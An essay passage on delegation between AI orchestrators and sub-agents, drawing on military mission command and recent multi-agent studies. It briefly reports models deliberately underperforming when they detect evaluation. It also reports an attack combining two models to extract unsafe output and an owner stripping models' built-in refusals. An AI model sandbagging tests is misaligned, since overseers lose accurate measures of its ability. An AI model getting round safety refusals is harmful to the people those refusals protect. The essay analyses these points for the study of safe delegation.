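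The old images are like the mushrooms. Suppose another sub-agent is building the sale page and relying on the old images. Nobody has sent the worker a list of the files that agent needs, and the owner's message doesn't include one. But the worker at least knows from the two-level purpose where to look for a conflict.

Grosz and Kraus wrote a specification for agents with explicit beliefs and intentions. They didn't test whether agents that share a reason succeed more often. A language-model agent that reads a reason in its brief also might not act on it when it has to replan.

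### Authority may only narrow

Authority is what an agent has permission to do. An agent may give a sub-agent the same authority as its own or a narrower version, but not permission that it lacks itself. If *A*₁ is what the orchestrator may do, *A*₂ what the page-speed agent may do and *A*₃ what the worker may do, then *A*₃ ⊆ *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁, and all three lie within what the owner authorised.

Suppose the owner allows any change to the website that the sale requires, but no email without the owner's approval. The orchestrator can limit the page-speed agent to image files and page code, and the page-speed agent can limit the worker to image files. Neither can approve an email, because the owner didn't give them that permission. If the worker thinks an email is necessary, it must send the question up the chain to the owner.

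The rule follows from Grosz and Kraus's definition of constraints, in which a subtask inherits every constraint on the larger task and adds any that come with the chosen method. Delegation can therefore never widen the range of permitted actions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* includes "authority containment" in its theory of delegated agents, which act under a mandate that the principal can revoke. It also points out that the agent assigning a subtask may not be the principal on whose behalf the work is done, so the worker may take its orders from the page-speed agent while its authority still comes from the owner.

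The worker can, however, know the purpose of the whole request while having permission to touch only the images. Knowing why the owner wants the website ready helps it choose among the actions it may take, but doesn't add to them. Similarly, the company that understood why the column had to cross still wasn't allowed to blow up the bridge. In the second model, overreach often means treating a purpose as a permission.

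A worker can't always tell whether the agents above it have followed the rule. If the page-speed agent writes "you may email customers about the new pages", the worker can't see whether the owner agreed. If the owner's message is attached, the worker can notice the contradiction and ask. Software can also enforce the rule by giving each sub-agent only the tools its task requires. A worker without access to the email account can't email anyone, even if every agent above it forgot the ban.

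Narrowing the worker's permissions can go too far. If the page-speed agent lets the worker delete images but not compress them, a worker that discovers the sale page can't use the best solution, compression. It can only leave the images alone and report what it found. If it can't report either, knowing the purpose is of little use to it.

Tool restrictions work better for the ban on emails than for the choice of images. The orchestrator can remove the email account in advance with one decision. To set a restriction that protected the sale page's pictures, someone would have to know that a deletion was coming and which files the page needed, and in the example no agent knew both.

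## Whether the conditions of mission command hold for AI agents

In the website example, a worker that knew about Friday's sale could save the sale page's pictures, but this alone doesn't make armies a good guide to AI delegation. The argument from precedent is that armies delegate under uncertainty and have learned to state the purpose of their orders, so orchestrators, which also delegate under uncertainty, should do the same. This argument holds only if sub-agents resemble subordinate officers in the ways that matter.

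Armies need mission command because communications fail and the people on the spot know things their superiors don't. It is safe because officers train alike, their superiors have reason to trust them, and they answer for what they do. In the inequality *d*(*b* − *a*)*V* > *oL*, the conditions that create the need raise the benefit on the left, and the safeguards lower *o*, the chance of overreach, on the right. An orchestrator that passes on a purpose when there is no need wastes some space in the brief, but one that does so without the safeguards may cause harm.

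Mission command also combines advice to tell subordinates the purpose, keep that statement short, and let subordinates depart from an order that no longer fits. Sub-agents may meet the conditions for one piece of advice but not another.

| Condition | Subordinate officers | Sub-agents | Effect on the precedent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Unreliable communication | Often lose contact in battle | Seldom lose contact with one another, but the user may be away | Limits the case for acting alone |
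| Local knowledge | See the ground | See only the files and pages they open | Strengthens the case for stating the purpose |
| Shared training | Same schools and doctrine | Identical, if they run on the same model | Holds, with a risk of shared mistakes |
| Shared history | Up to several years with the commander | None with this user | Defeats the advice to be brief |
| Trust | Rests on past conduct | Rests on tests that may not carry over | Limits how much freedom to give |
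| Answerability | Can lose rank or command | None | Defeats any licence to override limits |
| Willingness to object | Varies with rank and habit | Low for any request that breaks no safety rule | Limits the value of a purpose that agents can't act on |

### Cheap messages and limited context

Messages between agents on the same service arrive in seconds and no enemy is jamming them, so lost contact, one of the main reasons for mission command, seldom affects ordinary software agents. It does affect military machines. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot that depends on a constant link to its operator gives the enemy a link to attack. Similarly, Major Cody Nichols, a U.S. Air Force cyber officer, argues in the War on the Rocks opinion article *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) that units sending their data to a vendor's servers create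 a chain that an adversary can cut or corrupt.

The agents may also be able to reach each other when they can't reach the user. If the owner goes to bed on Thursday night, the worker can still contact the page-speed agent and the orchestrator, but neither can find out whether the owner would accept a sale page without pictures.

AI agents lack context more often than they lack a communication link. Designers deliberately keep each sub-agent's context window separate, so two agents with a perfect link can still know very different things. Armies also limit the information they pass on. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that mission command depends on an uneven flow, with detailed data going up from the field and short statements of intent coming down. It cites research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who found that people's decisions improve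 with more information up to a point, then get worse.

In Claude Code, little text passes between the main agent and a sub-agent, because the sub-agent returns only a final report. The main agent therefore has less information about the files than a commander who receives detailed data has about the battlefield. This strengthens the case for letting the sub-agent settle the details, and it reduces the danger, described in the article, that leaders who can see everything start to micromanage.

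### Local knowledge

Only the worker opens the website's files, so it is better placed than the orchestrator to notice that an old image appears on a draft page. But an agent sees only what it opens, whereas a platoon leader can hardly miss enemy guns firing from the next ridge. An agent may need to know the purpose to decide where to look, so stating the purpose may matter more for agents than for soldiers.

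Local knowledge can still mislead when each agent has a different piece of it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical planning system that gives supply, strikes and intelligence collection to separate sub-agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans may assume different timetables and different positions for the same forces, and the conflict appears only when the orchestrator combines them. Knowing the purpose of the campaign would not have told any sub-agent what the others had assumed.

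### Shared training without a shared past

Two copies of one model share more training than any two officers do. They probably agree on the meaning of a word such as "delay", whereas some of the officers in Shattuck and Woods's simulation did not. The copies also know a lot about shops in general, so a brief needn't explain that customers like to see pictures of what they are buying.

AI agents have no history with this owner, though. A company commander may know from experience that the battalion commander hates last-minute changes, but a sub-agent that starts with an empty context window can't know that the owner's customers complained about emails last spring. The sub-agent has much of what Pigeau and McCann call implicit intent when it comes to people in general, but none specific to the owner.

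It is uncertain how much the lack of shared history matters. In Shattuck and Woods's simulation, officers who had served longer under their commander did not match the commander's decisions more often. But all of them had read the commander's own order, while a sub-agent often hasn't seen the original request.

The Army wants a commander's intent to be short partly because soldiers must remember it under fire, and it can be short because they share the commander's background. Neither reason applies well to a sub-agent. Its brief stays in its context window unless the software replaces it with a summary, and it may not know what is particular to this user. An orchestrator should spell that out, as far as space allows.

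Agents with identical training can also make identical mistakes. Nichols points out that one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others, but a fault in one agent can, because the others may run on the same model. Richard and colleagues warn that groups of agents built on one or two models can fail together in ways that tests of a single system won't reveal, and suggest buying from several suppliers. A back-brief may also miss a shared mistake. If the page-speed agent has misread "ready for Friday's sale", a worker running on the same model may well misread it the same way and repeat the mistake back.

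Nichols notes that a commander who controls an AI model can find a flaw in one copy and then retrain all of them. This is an advantage over human officers, because an army cannot correct a habit of mind in a thousand of them at once.

### Competence and trust

The Army tells commanders to judge subordinates' competence before giving them freedom. A person who succeeds at a hard task can usually do an easy one. Nichols shows that this inference fails for AI models, using results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols therefore wants commanders to certify agents on the mission's actual tasks.

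A good test result can go out of date. Richard and colleagues explain that an agent with a lasting memory can change its behaviour as the memory grows, although the software version stays the same and nothing prompts a new test. They reason from 240 testing practices in public documents and about a dozen interviews, and tested no systems themselves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* reports that, in experiments, leading models have noticed they were being evaluated and have sometimes deliberately performed worse. A record built on such tests may not show how the agent behaves at work.

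Trusting each agent also doesn't justify trusting a chain of them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The attackers combined the models themselves, so the figure doesn't apply directly to an orchestrator and its sub-agents, but the experiment shows that testing models separately can miss a serious failure.

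In military doctrine, trust is mutual, so soldiers must believe that their commander will support them when they take a reasonable risk. In a 2020 note for the Association of the United States Army, R. J. Bunker rated how well the principles of mission command apply to armed robots, and judged that mutual trust did not apply. Hepworth and colleagues agree, because the machine can't trust the commander. They propose replacing mutual trust with one-way confidence in the machine, within set bounds. This seems enough for most purposes, since a sub-agent doesn't need reassurance before it acts.

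People may also trust a machine for the wrong reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might take this for loyalty, when the vehicle is only following the radio beacon because of a quirk in its training.

### Answerability

An officer who exceeds orders can lose a command, and the UN threatened to send Nordbat 2's commander home for doing so. A sub-agent faces no such penalty. Nichols writes that a commander can withdraw an agent that fails, but that the agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. He places all responsibility on the commander who deployed the agents, even for orders that the agents issued and no human wrote.

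The prospect of a penalty gives officers a reason to think carefully before departing from an order, and gives their superiors a reason to expect that care. Restricting a sub-agent's tools can provide some of the same protection. Fear of blame also makes some officers wait for instructions when they should act, but a sub-agent has no career to protect, so it lacks this reason to wait.

The lack of penalties for sub-agents does little damage when a decision is small and easy to undo, but it matters much more when the decision is whether to respect a user's limits. The German regulations of 1888 obliged officers to act on their own judgement, even against earlier directives, but those officers had to answer for the result. An orchestrator can't hold a sub-agent to account in the same way if the sub-agent has nothing to lose. The fact that armies let good officers override orders therefore doesn't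 justify letting sub-agents override a user's limits. There is still reason to tell sub-agents the purpose, since they can use it to choose among permitted actions.

### The zone of indifference

Mission command relies on subordinates to notice when an order has stopped making sense and to speak up. An AI agent may not, because an odd order can fall inside its zone of indifference, as the worker's order to delete old images did. Conscience and experience help set the limits of this zone in people, while safety training and the developer's standing instructions set them in current AI systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that in a long chain each agent can become an "unthinking router rather than a responsible actor".

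The same work describes a related problem, first studied in aviation and later in medicine. A steep authority gradient, a large gap in experience or rank, makes juniors reluctant to question a senior. It also leads seniors to overestimate what juniors know and so give them incomplete instructions. A sub-agent may behave like the junior, whether the order comes from a person or another agent, because its training rewards following instructions and pleasing whoever gives them.

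*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "dynamic cognitive friction" as a remedy. An agent should recognise when a request is technically safe but too ambiguous in context, and then challenge the sender or ask a human to check. But to do this, the agent needs something to compare the request with. For example, deleting old images two days before a sale seems strange only to someone who knows about the sale. Passing on the purpose therefore narrows the zone of indifference, provided the agent uses that information.

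Soldiers have such zones too. Some officers in Shattuck and Woods's simulation stuck to their mission after events had put the larger aim at risk, so this difference is one of degree.

Some owners may widen the zone deliberately. Nichols removes the built-in refusals from the models he runs at home because they interfere with his agents' work, then tests the models again. He would let the armed forces do the same if they also trained the models on the law of war and had officials certify the result. An army that did this would depend heavily on the new training, because it would have removed the models' existing tendency to refuse.

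### Decisions that pass to the orchestrator

In mission command, a commander chooses which decisions to hand down. Richard and colleagues argue that agentic systems can shift who makes decisions without anyone choosing to. They use David Alberts and Richard Hayes's framework, which describes command by who may decide what, who talks to whom, and who knows what. An agent that picks its own sources affects who decides, because it determines what information the commander will reason from. An agent with a tool for reassigning units can reassign them even if no commander explicitly authorised it.

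In one of their scenarios, a system coordinates several levels of command and reorders priorities as a campaign develops. It might reorder them because new intelligence has arrived, as its designers wanted, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The output looks the same either way. A change at one echelon also leads to new tasks at the echelons below, so the uncertainty extends to those tasks too. A commander could tell the two causes apart only if the system also reported the purpose it was working toward.

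In a human headquarters, officers planning supply talk with officers planning strikes, and they often catch mistakes this way. Richard and colleagues argue that this checking disappears when an orchestrator replaces those conversations. They infer this from the design of such systems and have not observed it in the field. If they are right, a good statement of intent may not be enough, and an orchestrator also needs some way for sub-agents, or a separate checker, to compare assumptions.

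### Proposals to direct machines by intent

Military writers have long wanted to give machines a commander's intent. Nichols mentions a July 2000 proposal for a "machine commander", work on letting soldiers express their intent to autonomous swarms, and a British officer's suggestion that the army promote a robot to corporal, with humans under its command.

Much of the technical work looked for a form of intent that a computer could process. Hepworth and colleagues describe JSwarm (2022), a language for guiding swarms of robots. It borrowed the structure of Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language, so that each phrase would translate directly into a meaning and need little computing power. Onto4MAT, from the same year, is a shared formal vocabulary that lets people and machines exchange information about a mission. In a 2023 paper, Kate Devitt proposed that commanders write advance control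 directives, which set out well-bounded actions that an autonomous system may take in a range of situations. She modeled them on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves.

These encodings can be useful even though a language model can read an intent in ordinary prose. A formal vocabulary can include a field for constraints, and a computer can detect when that field is empty. It can't check ordinary prose for omissions in this way. Hepworth and colleagues still think that a real mission would need the intent in a form that a machine can act on.

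Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command in response to meaningful human control, a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons. Under meaningful human control, an operator oversees a system directly and can intervene. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this defeats the point of autonomy and doesn't work when communications fail. Under their proposal, the machine acts on its own within the bounds of a commander's intent, while people remain accountable through the existing chain of command. They also expect a machine that receives an intent to split its mission and delegate the parts to other machines.

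They illustrate the idea with a fictional battle. A soldier needs urgent surgery and aircraft can't reach him, so the commander sends him to a field hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one and tells it to prioritize concealment over speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. It briefs the mission back and sets off. When its tracks raise more dust than expected, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3% to the travel time, and reports the change.

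Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails, so it takes the detour at once to save time. The commander learns of it partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly, since the vehicle exceeded its threshold to serve the larger intent.

The vehicle's choice is sensible here because the threshold was meant to protect the casualty, and the vehicle could detect that the casualty was stable. But if the commander had closed a path because friendly artillery was about to fire on it, relaxing that restriction when the link failed could have killed the soldier. The vehicle would need to know which restrictions it may relax when out of contact, just as the company commander in the river example needs to know that the ban on destroying the bridge still applies when the radio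 is dead.

Partly because of this vignette, Hepworth and colleagues change Bunker's rating of commander's intent for machines from "yes and no" to "yes". They do the same for mission orders, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, with qualifications for the last two. They chose the vignette's outcome, so it can illustrate what they mean but can't show how often a real vehicle would choose well. They also concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has properly defined what it would mean for the machine. The vignette has one commander and one vehicle, so it doesn't test whether the intent would be preserved if it were passed on to other machines.

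Nichols argues from his own experience. He runs dozens of agents at home, with the mission of buying underpriced AI hardware before resellers do. He writes, "I do not use agents. I command them", and says that they work within his intent even when he is unreachable. He says he knows that agents can receive intent because he failed to convey it, improved, and eventually learned how. He does not compare his agents with ones given only tasks, and he admits that nobody audits him and that a failure costs only his own money.

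His plan for the armed forces is more cautious than his title suggests. About half a dozen officers would each spend a year running a unit of agents with ten humans. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. The officers would keep records of the agents' orders to one another, which could supply some of the evidence that his own experience doesn't provide.

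### Whether agents can delegate intent

Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, say that an agent can pass obligations to another agent but not its intent. They define intent as an internal state made up of a goal, a plan, and a readiness to commit to the plan. An agent that receives a responsibility may form its own intent.

Their example is a hospital system that matches patients to clinical trials. The matching agent intends to find the best trials for a patient, and the physician intends to make sure any enrolment is safe and appropriate. If the physician goes off duty, the hospital can pass the obligation to decide on enrolment to a colleague, but the colleague must still form their own intention to protect the patient.

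Milosevic and Rabhi record these duties in digital tokens. A burden token represents an obligation, a permit token a permission, and an embargo token a prohibition. In the hospital, an embargo stops every AI agent from making the final decision, and the software can check that nobody reads a patient's data without recorded consent. The tokens also record who gave which duty to whom. Legal responsibility stays with people and organisations.

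By Milosevic and Rabhi's definition, a battalion commander can't transfer intent to a company commander either. In military doctrine, intent is a statement that the subordinate must understand and turn into a plan. Milosevic and Rabhi describe much the same process when they say that the receiving agent forms its own intent, so their view doesn't undermine the precedent. It does mean that an agent may receive a statement of purpose without adopting it, as happened with many of Shattuck and Woods's officers. Their framework also has a place for the purpose, because each community of agents and people exists to achieve a shared objective.

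Tokens suit limits well. If the owner's ban on unapproved emails were an embargo on every agent in the chain, it would bind the worker even if the page-speed agent thought it irrelevant to images. But obligations without a purpose don't solve the original problem. A worker obliged to delete images older than 90 days would fulfil that obligation by deleting the sale page's pictures, and the records would show that every agent had done its duty.

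### Asking instead of deciding

A different objection is that agents don't need initiative. Soldiers act alone because they often can't reach their superiors, but agents can exchange messages easily, so a sub-agent in doubt should ask. Army doctrine partly supports this, since under it a subordinate with time and a working radio should report and recommend before departing from an order. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly calls for agents to challenge ambiguous requests.

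This is a good reason to give sub-agents less freedom than an officer who is out of contact. When a deletion can't be undone and the owner is awake, the worker should ask. But asking has drawbacks beyond the price of a message. Each question and answer takes up room in the context window of the agent that receives it. If thirty workers each ask two questions, their orchestrators must read and answer sixty, and may have to pass the difficult ones to the owner. That removes much of the benefit of delegating. The owner may also take hours to reply. If a sub-agent returns only a final report, its question may arrive after the images have been deleted.

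The agent above may not know the answer either. In the website example, the page-speed agent doesn't know about the sale. If the worker asks whether it may delete an old image, the page-speed agent will probably say yes, because it ordered such deletions. Asking helps only if the question reaches someone who knows the purpose, and an agent with no reason to doubt its own answer won't pass the question on.

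Asking also requires the worker to notice a problem. A worker that knows only the age limit has no reason to ask about the eleven old images on the draft sale page, whereas one that knows about the sale can point them out and ask whether to compress them instead.

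## Experiments on giving sub-agents the overall goal

Controlled experiments can test whether a sub-agent uses a purpose it receives, which many of Shattuck and Woods's officers apparently failed to do.

*Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called GAD, in which every agent's context holds the user's original instruction, the goal of the agent's own subtask, and the acceptance conditions its result must meet. This is close to the fullest brief in the website example, which includes both the owner's message and the purposes that agents add as they delegate.

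GAD starts with one agent working on the whole task. That agent may split off subtasks only in response to something it finds while working, and it must cite the step where it found it. A simple program without a language model checks each request and passes finished results to the agents that need them. When an agent concludes that it is done, a fresh copy of the model checks its evidence against the goal and every acceptance condition. The task is complete only after the first agent's result passes a check against the user's own instruction.

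### How often agents went off track

Before building GAD, Shen and colleagues compared a single agent with six common arrangements of several agents. In three of these, the agents exchanged messages over fixed links, either in a line, through a central agent, or each with every other. The other three were a series of fixed roles, an orchestrator that tracked progress, and sub-agents in Anthropic's style. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands into a computer. Another model, GPT-5.5, read the steps and judged whether each advanced the original goal.

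The multi-agent systems went off track two to five times as often as the single agent. Nearly all of their off-track steps repeated something an agent had already tried. A worker that deletes the sale page's pictures makes a different kind of mistake, because it isn't repeating an earlier step. Either such mistakes were rare in these tasks or the judge missed them. The result mainly shows that agents with separate contexts don't know what the others have done, which they wouldn't learn from a statement of purpose.

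New sub-agents' commands also failed at up to 2.3 times the rate in their first two steps as in later ones. Between 4% and 30% of messages between agents were irrelevant to the receiver, with the highest rates in the systems that compressed messages most. Shen and colleagues conclude that the new agents lacked background. That is plausible, although any agent makes some mistakes while it finds its way around unfamiliar files.

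GAD's new agents did not have this difficulty. About 10% of their commands failed in the first two steps and about 10% later on, compared with 36% and 18% in the line arrangement. GAD gave its agents verified results from earlier subtasks as well as the goal, so the improvement can't be credited to the goal alone. The comparison also covers only the seven of 45 tasks on which GAD chose to delegate.

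On the same seven tasks, 10.2% of GAD's steps strayed from the assigned subtask, against 14.9% for the Anthropic-style sub-agents and 37.7% for the fixed roles. This measure is based on how closely agents follow their subtasks, so the judge could have marked down a worker that stopped deleting images because the sale page needed them, even though stopping served the owner.

A separate team's paper, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "goal drift" for cases in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal. In its example, an agent that verifies answers keeps rejecting ones that already satisfy the user. Each rejection makes sense if the agent's own goal is to accept only answers beyond doubt, but the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure.

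This team's remedy is a supervising agent that is given the overall goal and the work so far, and intervenes when it judges that the system has drifted. In a system of five agents with different roles, adding an untrained supervisor made the results worse. After the researchers trained the supervisor by rewarding interventions that led to better final results, it raised performance by 5.34 points. Both versions were given the overall goal, so the difference came from learning when and how to act on it. A sub-agent has a narrower job than a supervisor, but it could have the same trouble using a stated goal to make better decisions.

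### What the GAD ablation removed

Shen, Wu and their co-authors tested GAD without what they call goal awareness to measure how much worse it did. They ran this ablation with two models on two benchmarks. One of these, SWE-bench Pro Hard-51, consists of 51 difficult programming tasks in large codebases.

| Model and benchmark | Tasks | Solved by full GAD | Solved without goal awareness | Difference |
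| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 64 (71.9%) | 62 (69.7%) | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Hard-51 | 51 | 34 (66.7%) | 30 (58.8%) | 4 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 57 (64.0%) | 54 (60.7%) | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, Hard-51 | 51 | 17 (33.3%) | 14 (27.5%) | 3 |

They describe the removed part only as "goal-related tracking mechanisms". In GAD, the goal appears in each agent's context and stays fixed while the plan grows, and the checking agent compares results with it. The ablation could have affected any of these, so a lower score doesn't show that sub-agents need to read the user's instruction.

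The results for Qwen3.7-Plus on Terminal-Bench suggest that the ablation affected more than the briefs. With this model, full GAD delegated part of the work on only two of the 89 tasks, yet removing goal awareness reduced the number of tasks solved by three overall. At least one of those losses must therefore come from a task that a single agent had handled from start to finish. Such an agent gets its goal directly from the user's instruction, so the ablation probably weakened its checking or its record of progress.

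Checking could matter a great deal by itself. In an earlier part of the study, Shen and colleagues divided 193 single-agent runs into three groups by how much of the agent's output went into checking its work. The group that checked least succeeded in 36% of runs, and the group that checked most succeeded in 74%. Agents may check more on tasks that are already going well, so checking may not explain the whole gap.

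The fall from 34 to 30 is too small to be reliable alone. Both versions attempted the same 51 tasks, so judging the fall requires knowing how many tasks changed from solved to unsolved and how many changed the other way, but Shen and colleagues give only the totals. Even if four tasks were lost and none gained, which would be the strongest case for a real drop, chance would put all four changes on the same side one time in eight. They also report no repeat runs, and an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

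The fall occurs in all four settings, though, and the total drops from 172 to 160 solved out of 280 attempts, so a real effect of a few points is plausible. The four settings aren't independent, however, because both models attempted the same tasks.

GAD solved 34 of the 51 tasks in Hard-51, while the best of the other multi-agent systems solved 22 (43.1%) with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best single agent solved 33. A single agent keeps the user's request in its own context, and on these tasks that worked nearly as well as GAD.

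### Bare instructions and fuller briefs

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instructs an orchestrator that researches difficult questions on the web to treat each sub-agent as a colleague joining the investigation for the first time. Each brief must state the subtask and explain why it matters to the larger question, what the orchestrator has established, what remains uncertain, and which leads it has ruled out.

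In one of their examples, the goal is to identify an Australian motorway whose builder had also completed the first section of a national rail upgrade. The orchestrator sent one sub-agent to look into the rail upgrade. A sub-agent told only to identify the upgrade could return just the project's name, whereas one that knew why the orchestrator was asking would see that it needed to find the builder.

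Lan and colleagues say that sub-agents with bare instructions tend to search aimlessly or look up facts that the orchestrator has already confirmed. They give this as a reason for their design but don't measure it separately. The closest they come to testing it is a comparison of three arrangements of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, on 200 items from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find online.

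| Arrangement | Score |
| :- | :- |
| One agent, no delegation | 47.7 |
| The same, with a tool for calling sub-agents and no guidance on using it | 50.0 |
| The full set of instructions, including fuller briefs | 57.7 |

The score rose 7.7 points at the last step, but fuller briefs were only one part of that step. The full instructions also urged the orchestrator to delegate more, and it did. They told sub-agents to cite a source for every important claim and told the orchestrator to verify whatever changed its direction. Any of these changes could have raised the score. The gain could also be due to chance, since treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 17 points for the difference.

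The team also trained a smaller model on records of successful research under these instructions. It scored 68.1 on the full BrowseComp, against 43.4 for the model it started from. Some of that gain has nothing to do with briefs, since the trained model still scored 52.0 on the 200 questions without sub-agents, against 43.5 for the original.

Each call to a sub-agent has two fields, "prompt" and "goal". The sub-agent receives only the prompt, while the goal is used to label its report when it comes back. Lan and colleagues warn the orchestrator about this in the tool's description. Without the warning, an orchestrator could put the purpose in the "goal" field and the sub-agent would never receive it.

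### Details that change or vanish in a handoff

An orchestrator can also add something false to a request. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models lists of simple facts to look up, such as the release years of five titles or the economic growth rates of four countries. In one setup, a single agent searched the web. In the others, an orchestrator without web access was either required or allowed to send each item to a sub-agent running on the same model.

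Delegation usually lowered accuracy. Across 32 combinations of model, topic and period, compulsory delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10. Optional delegation did worse in 22 and better in seven. The losses were largest for facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, where the single agent averaged 75% and the two delegating arrangements averaged 66% and 64%.

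One list included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, the orchestrator, had no information about the book and prompted its sub-agent for the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent reported 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the user's question. For another new novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 requested information about a film. The right book appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but the sub-agent still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that on.

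Orchestrators often added such details. When GPT-5 delegated recent titles and named the kind of work, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time. For older books that it recognised, 76% to 93% of the kinds it named were correct, so adding them usually helped. An instruction never to add anything would therefore remove useful hints along with the errors.

The model of restatement in the website example counted only points that disappear. In these cases the orchestrator added a guess to the request, and the sub-agent couldn't tell it from the user's words. Attaching the original request could have helped. The user's request for *The Night We Met* didn't say the titles were books, but a sub-agent that saw the whole list might have recognised some of the others as novels, and would at least have seen that the user hadn't used the word "song".

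Information was also lost when sub-agents reported back to the orchestrator. When a website blocked access to a page, single agents answered 73% of the affected items correctly, against 54% under compulsory delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent can see that the page was blocked and try another source, whereas an orchestrator sees only the sub-agent's final answer. On the growth-rate questions, Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to report such failures. GPT-5 improved by eight or nine points but stayed far below its score as a single agent, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got worse.

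These experiments show that a handoff can do damage even when the task is simple and nothing unforeseen happens. They don't test whether stating the purpose helps, because a lookup has little purpose beyond the question itself.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of a single detail. The benchmark asks a model to interview a simulated business user and then build an AI agent for that business. In the researchers' own set-up, the orchestrator conducts the interview and a coding sub-agent writes the program from the orchestrator's brief.

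For three of the seven tasks, the finished program receives documents as attachments, with their contents in a field called "file_data". The orchestrator's instructions give this name. In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 was the orchestrator for creating an agent that checks contracts for violations of company policy. It told the coding sub-agent that the document text was whatever was in the input. The sub-agent guessed at other field names, and the finished program never read the contract. That build scored 0.37, while another, whose brief mentioned "file data", scored 0.50.

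Srivastava and colleagues searched the code from 292 builds and found this loss in 29 (9.9%). Only the 126 builds with attachments could lose the field, and the rate among those was 23%. This is a lower bound, because the researchers didn't count cases in which the orchestrator mentioned the field only after the sub-agent had written the code. They also expect orchestrators to lose business rules and the user's answers, which a search for one word can't detect.

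How often the field was lost depended heavily on the model. In 18 builds with attachments per model, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it four times, and gpt-oss-120b lost it eight times. Newer models may therefore need less protection, although no losses in 18 builds is still compatible with a true loss rate of around 15%. Three of the models always read the attachments when they worked in their makers' own programming tools, where the same agent reads the specification and writes the code.

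Even if the sub-agent had known that the program's purpose was to review contracts, it would still have had to guess the field's name, though it might have noticed that it needed to ask. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the sub-agent the specification as a file, which would work like attaching the owner's message.

### When the user's aim changes

Attaching the user's words to a brief can mislead the worker if the user changes their mind. For example, if the owner writes on Wednesday that the sale has moved to Monday, a brief that quotes the first message now gives the worker the wrong date.

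Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, study what they call intent drift, in which parts of a request that the user has replaced or withdrawn still influence the result. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, turns ordinary tasks with known answers into conversations in which a simulated user states a requirement and later replaces it, or adds a constraint and later drops it. The researchers included a dropped constraint only if obeying it would make the agent get the task wrong.

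Eight models attempted 125 tasks. When the user gave the final request in a single message, the models earned full marks on 58% to 64% of the tasks. When they had to work out the same request from a conversation with many changes, they did so on only 18% to 26%. Every model's rate fell by at least 34 percentage points.

Conversations with more changes were also longer, so Zhang and colleagues built a control that gave the final request in the first message and then added the same number of turns without changing anything. The control's mean score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message, while conversations with changes scored 0.469. Length alone explains little of the loss. The control doesn't separate the effect of obeying old requirements from the effect of confusion over which were current.

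Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help. With one model on conversations of medium difficulty, two programs that compress an agent's history scored 0.354 and 0.392, against 0.367 with no compression. A summary can keep both the old date and the new one without making clear which applies. When Zhang and colleagues added a separate step that listed the current requirements before the agent began its answer, the score rose to 0.467. A perfect list raised it to 0.549, still far below 0.778, perhaps because the old conversation remained in the agent's context.

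The agents in these tests worked alone, so the results apply to delegation only by inference. A sub-agent with a fresh context never saw the superseded requirements, so if its brief states the current aim correctly, it is in much the same position as a model that receives the final request in one message. But an orchestrator that has misread the changes will pass the misreading to every sub-agent. If software attached the owner's entire conversation instead, each sub-agent would have to sort out the changes for itself, which the eight models did badly. A short statement of the current purpose and limits, confirmed by the owner and attached word for word, would avoid both problems. In one IntentFlux test, with agents that used tools, restating the final request at the end of the conversation hid the loss that otherwise appeared.

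The orchestrator may also need to correct a sub-agent that is already working when the owner's message arrives. It can do so only if its new brief can reach the sub-agent, and a sub-agent that returns only a final report may not check for messages.

### The experiment that would settle it

None of these six studies changes the stated purpose while keeping everything else the same. An experiment that did so could pair each of the four briefs from the website example with two versions of each task. In one version, the plan works because no old image appears on the sale page, so the worker can safely delete them all. In the other, the plan fails because the sale page uses eleven of the old images. The worker would have the same model, tools and files in both versions, and the subtask would be worded the same way in every condition.

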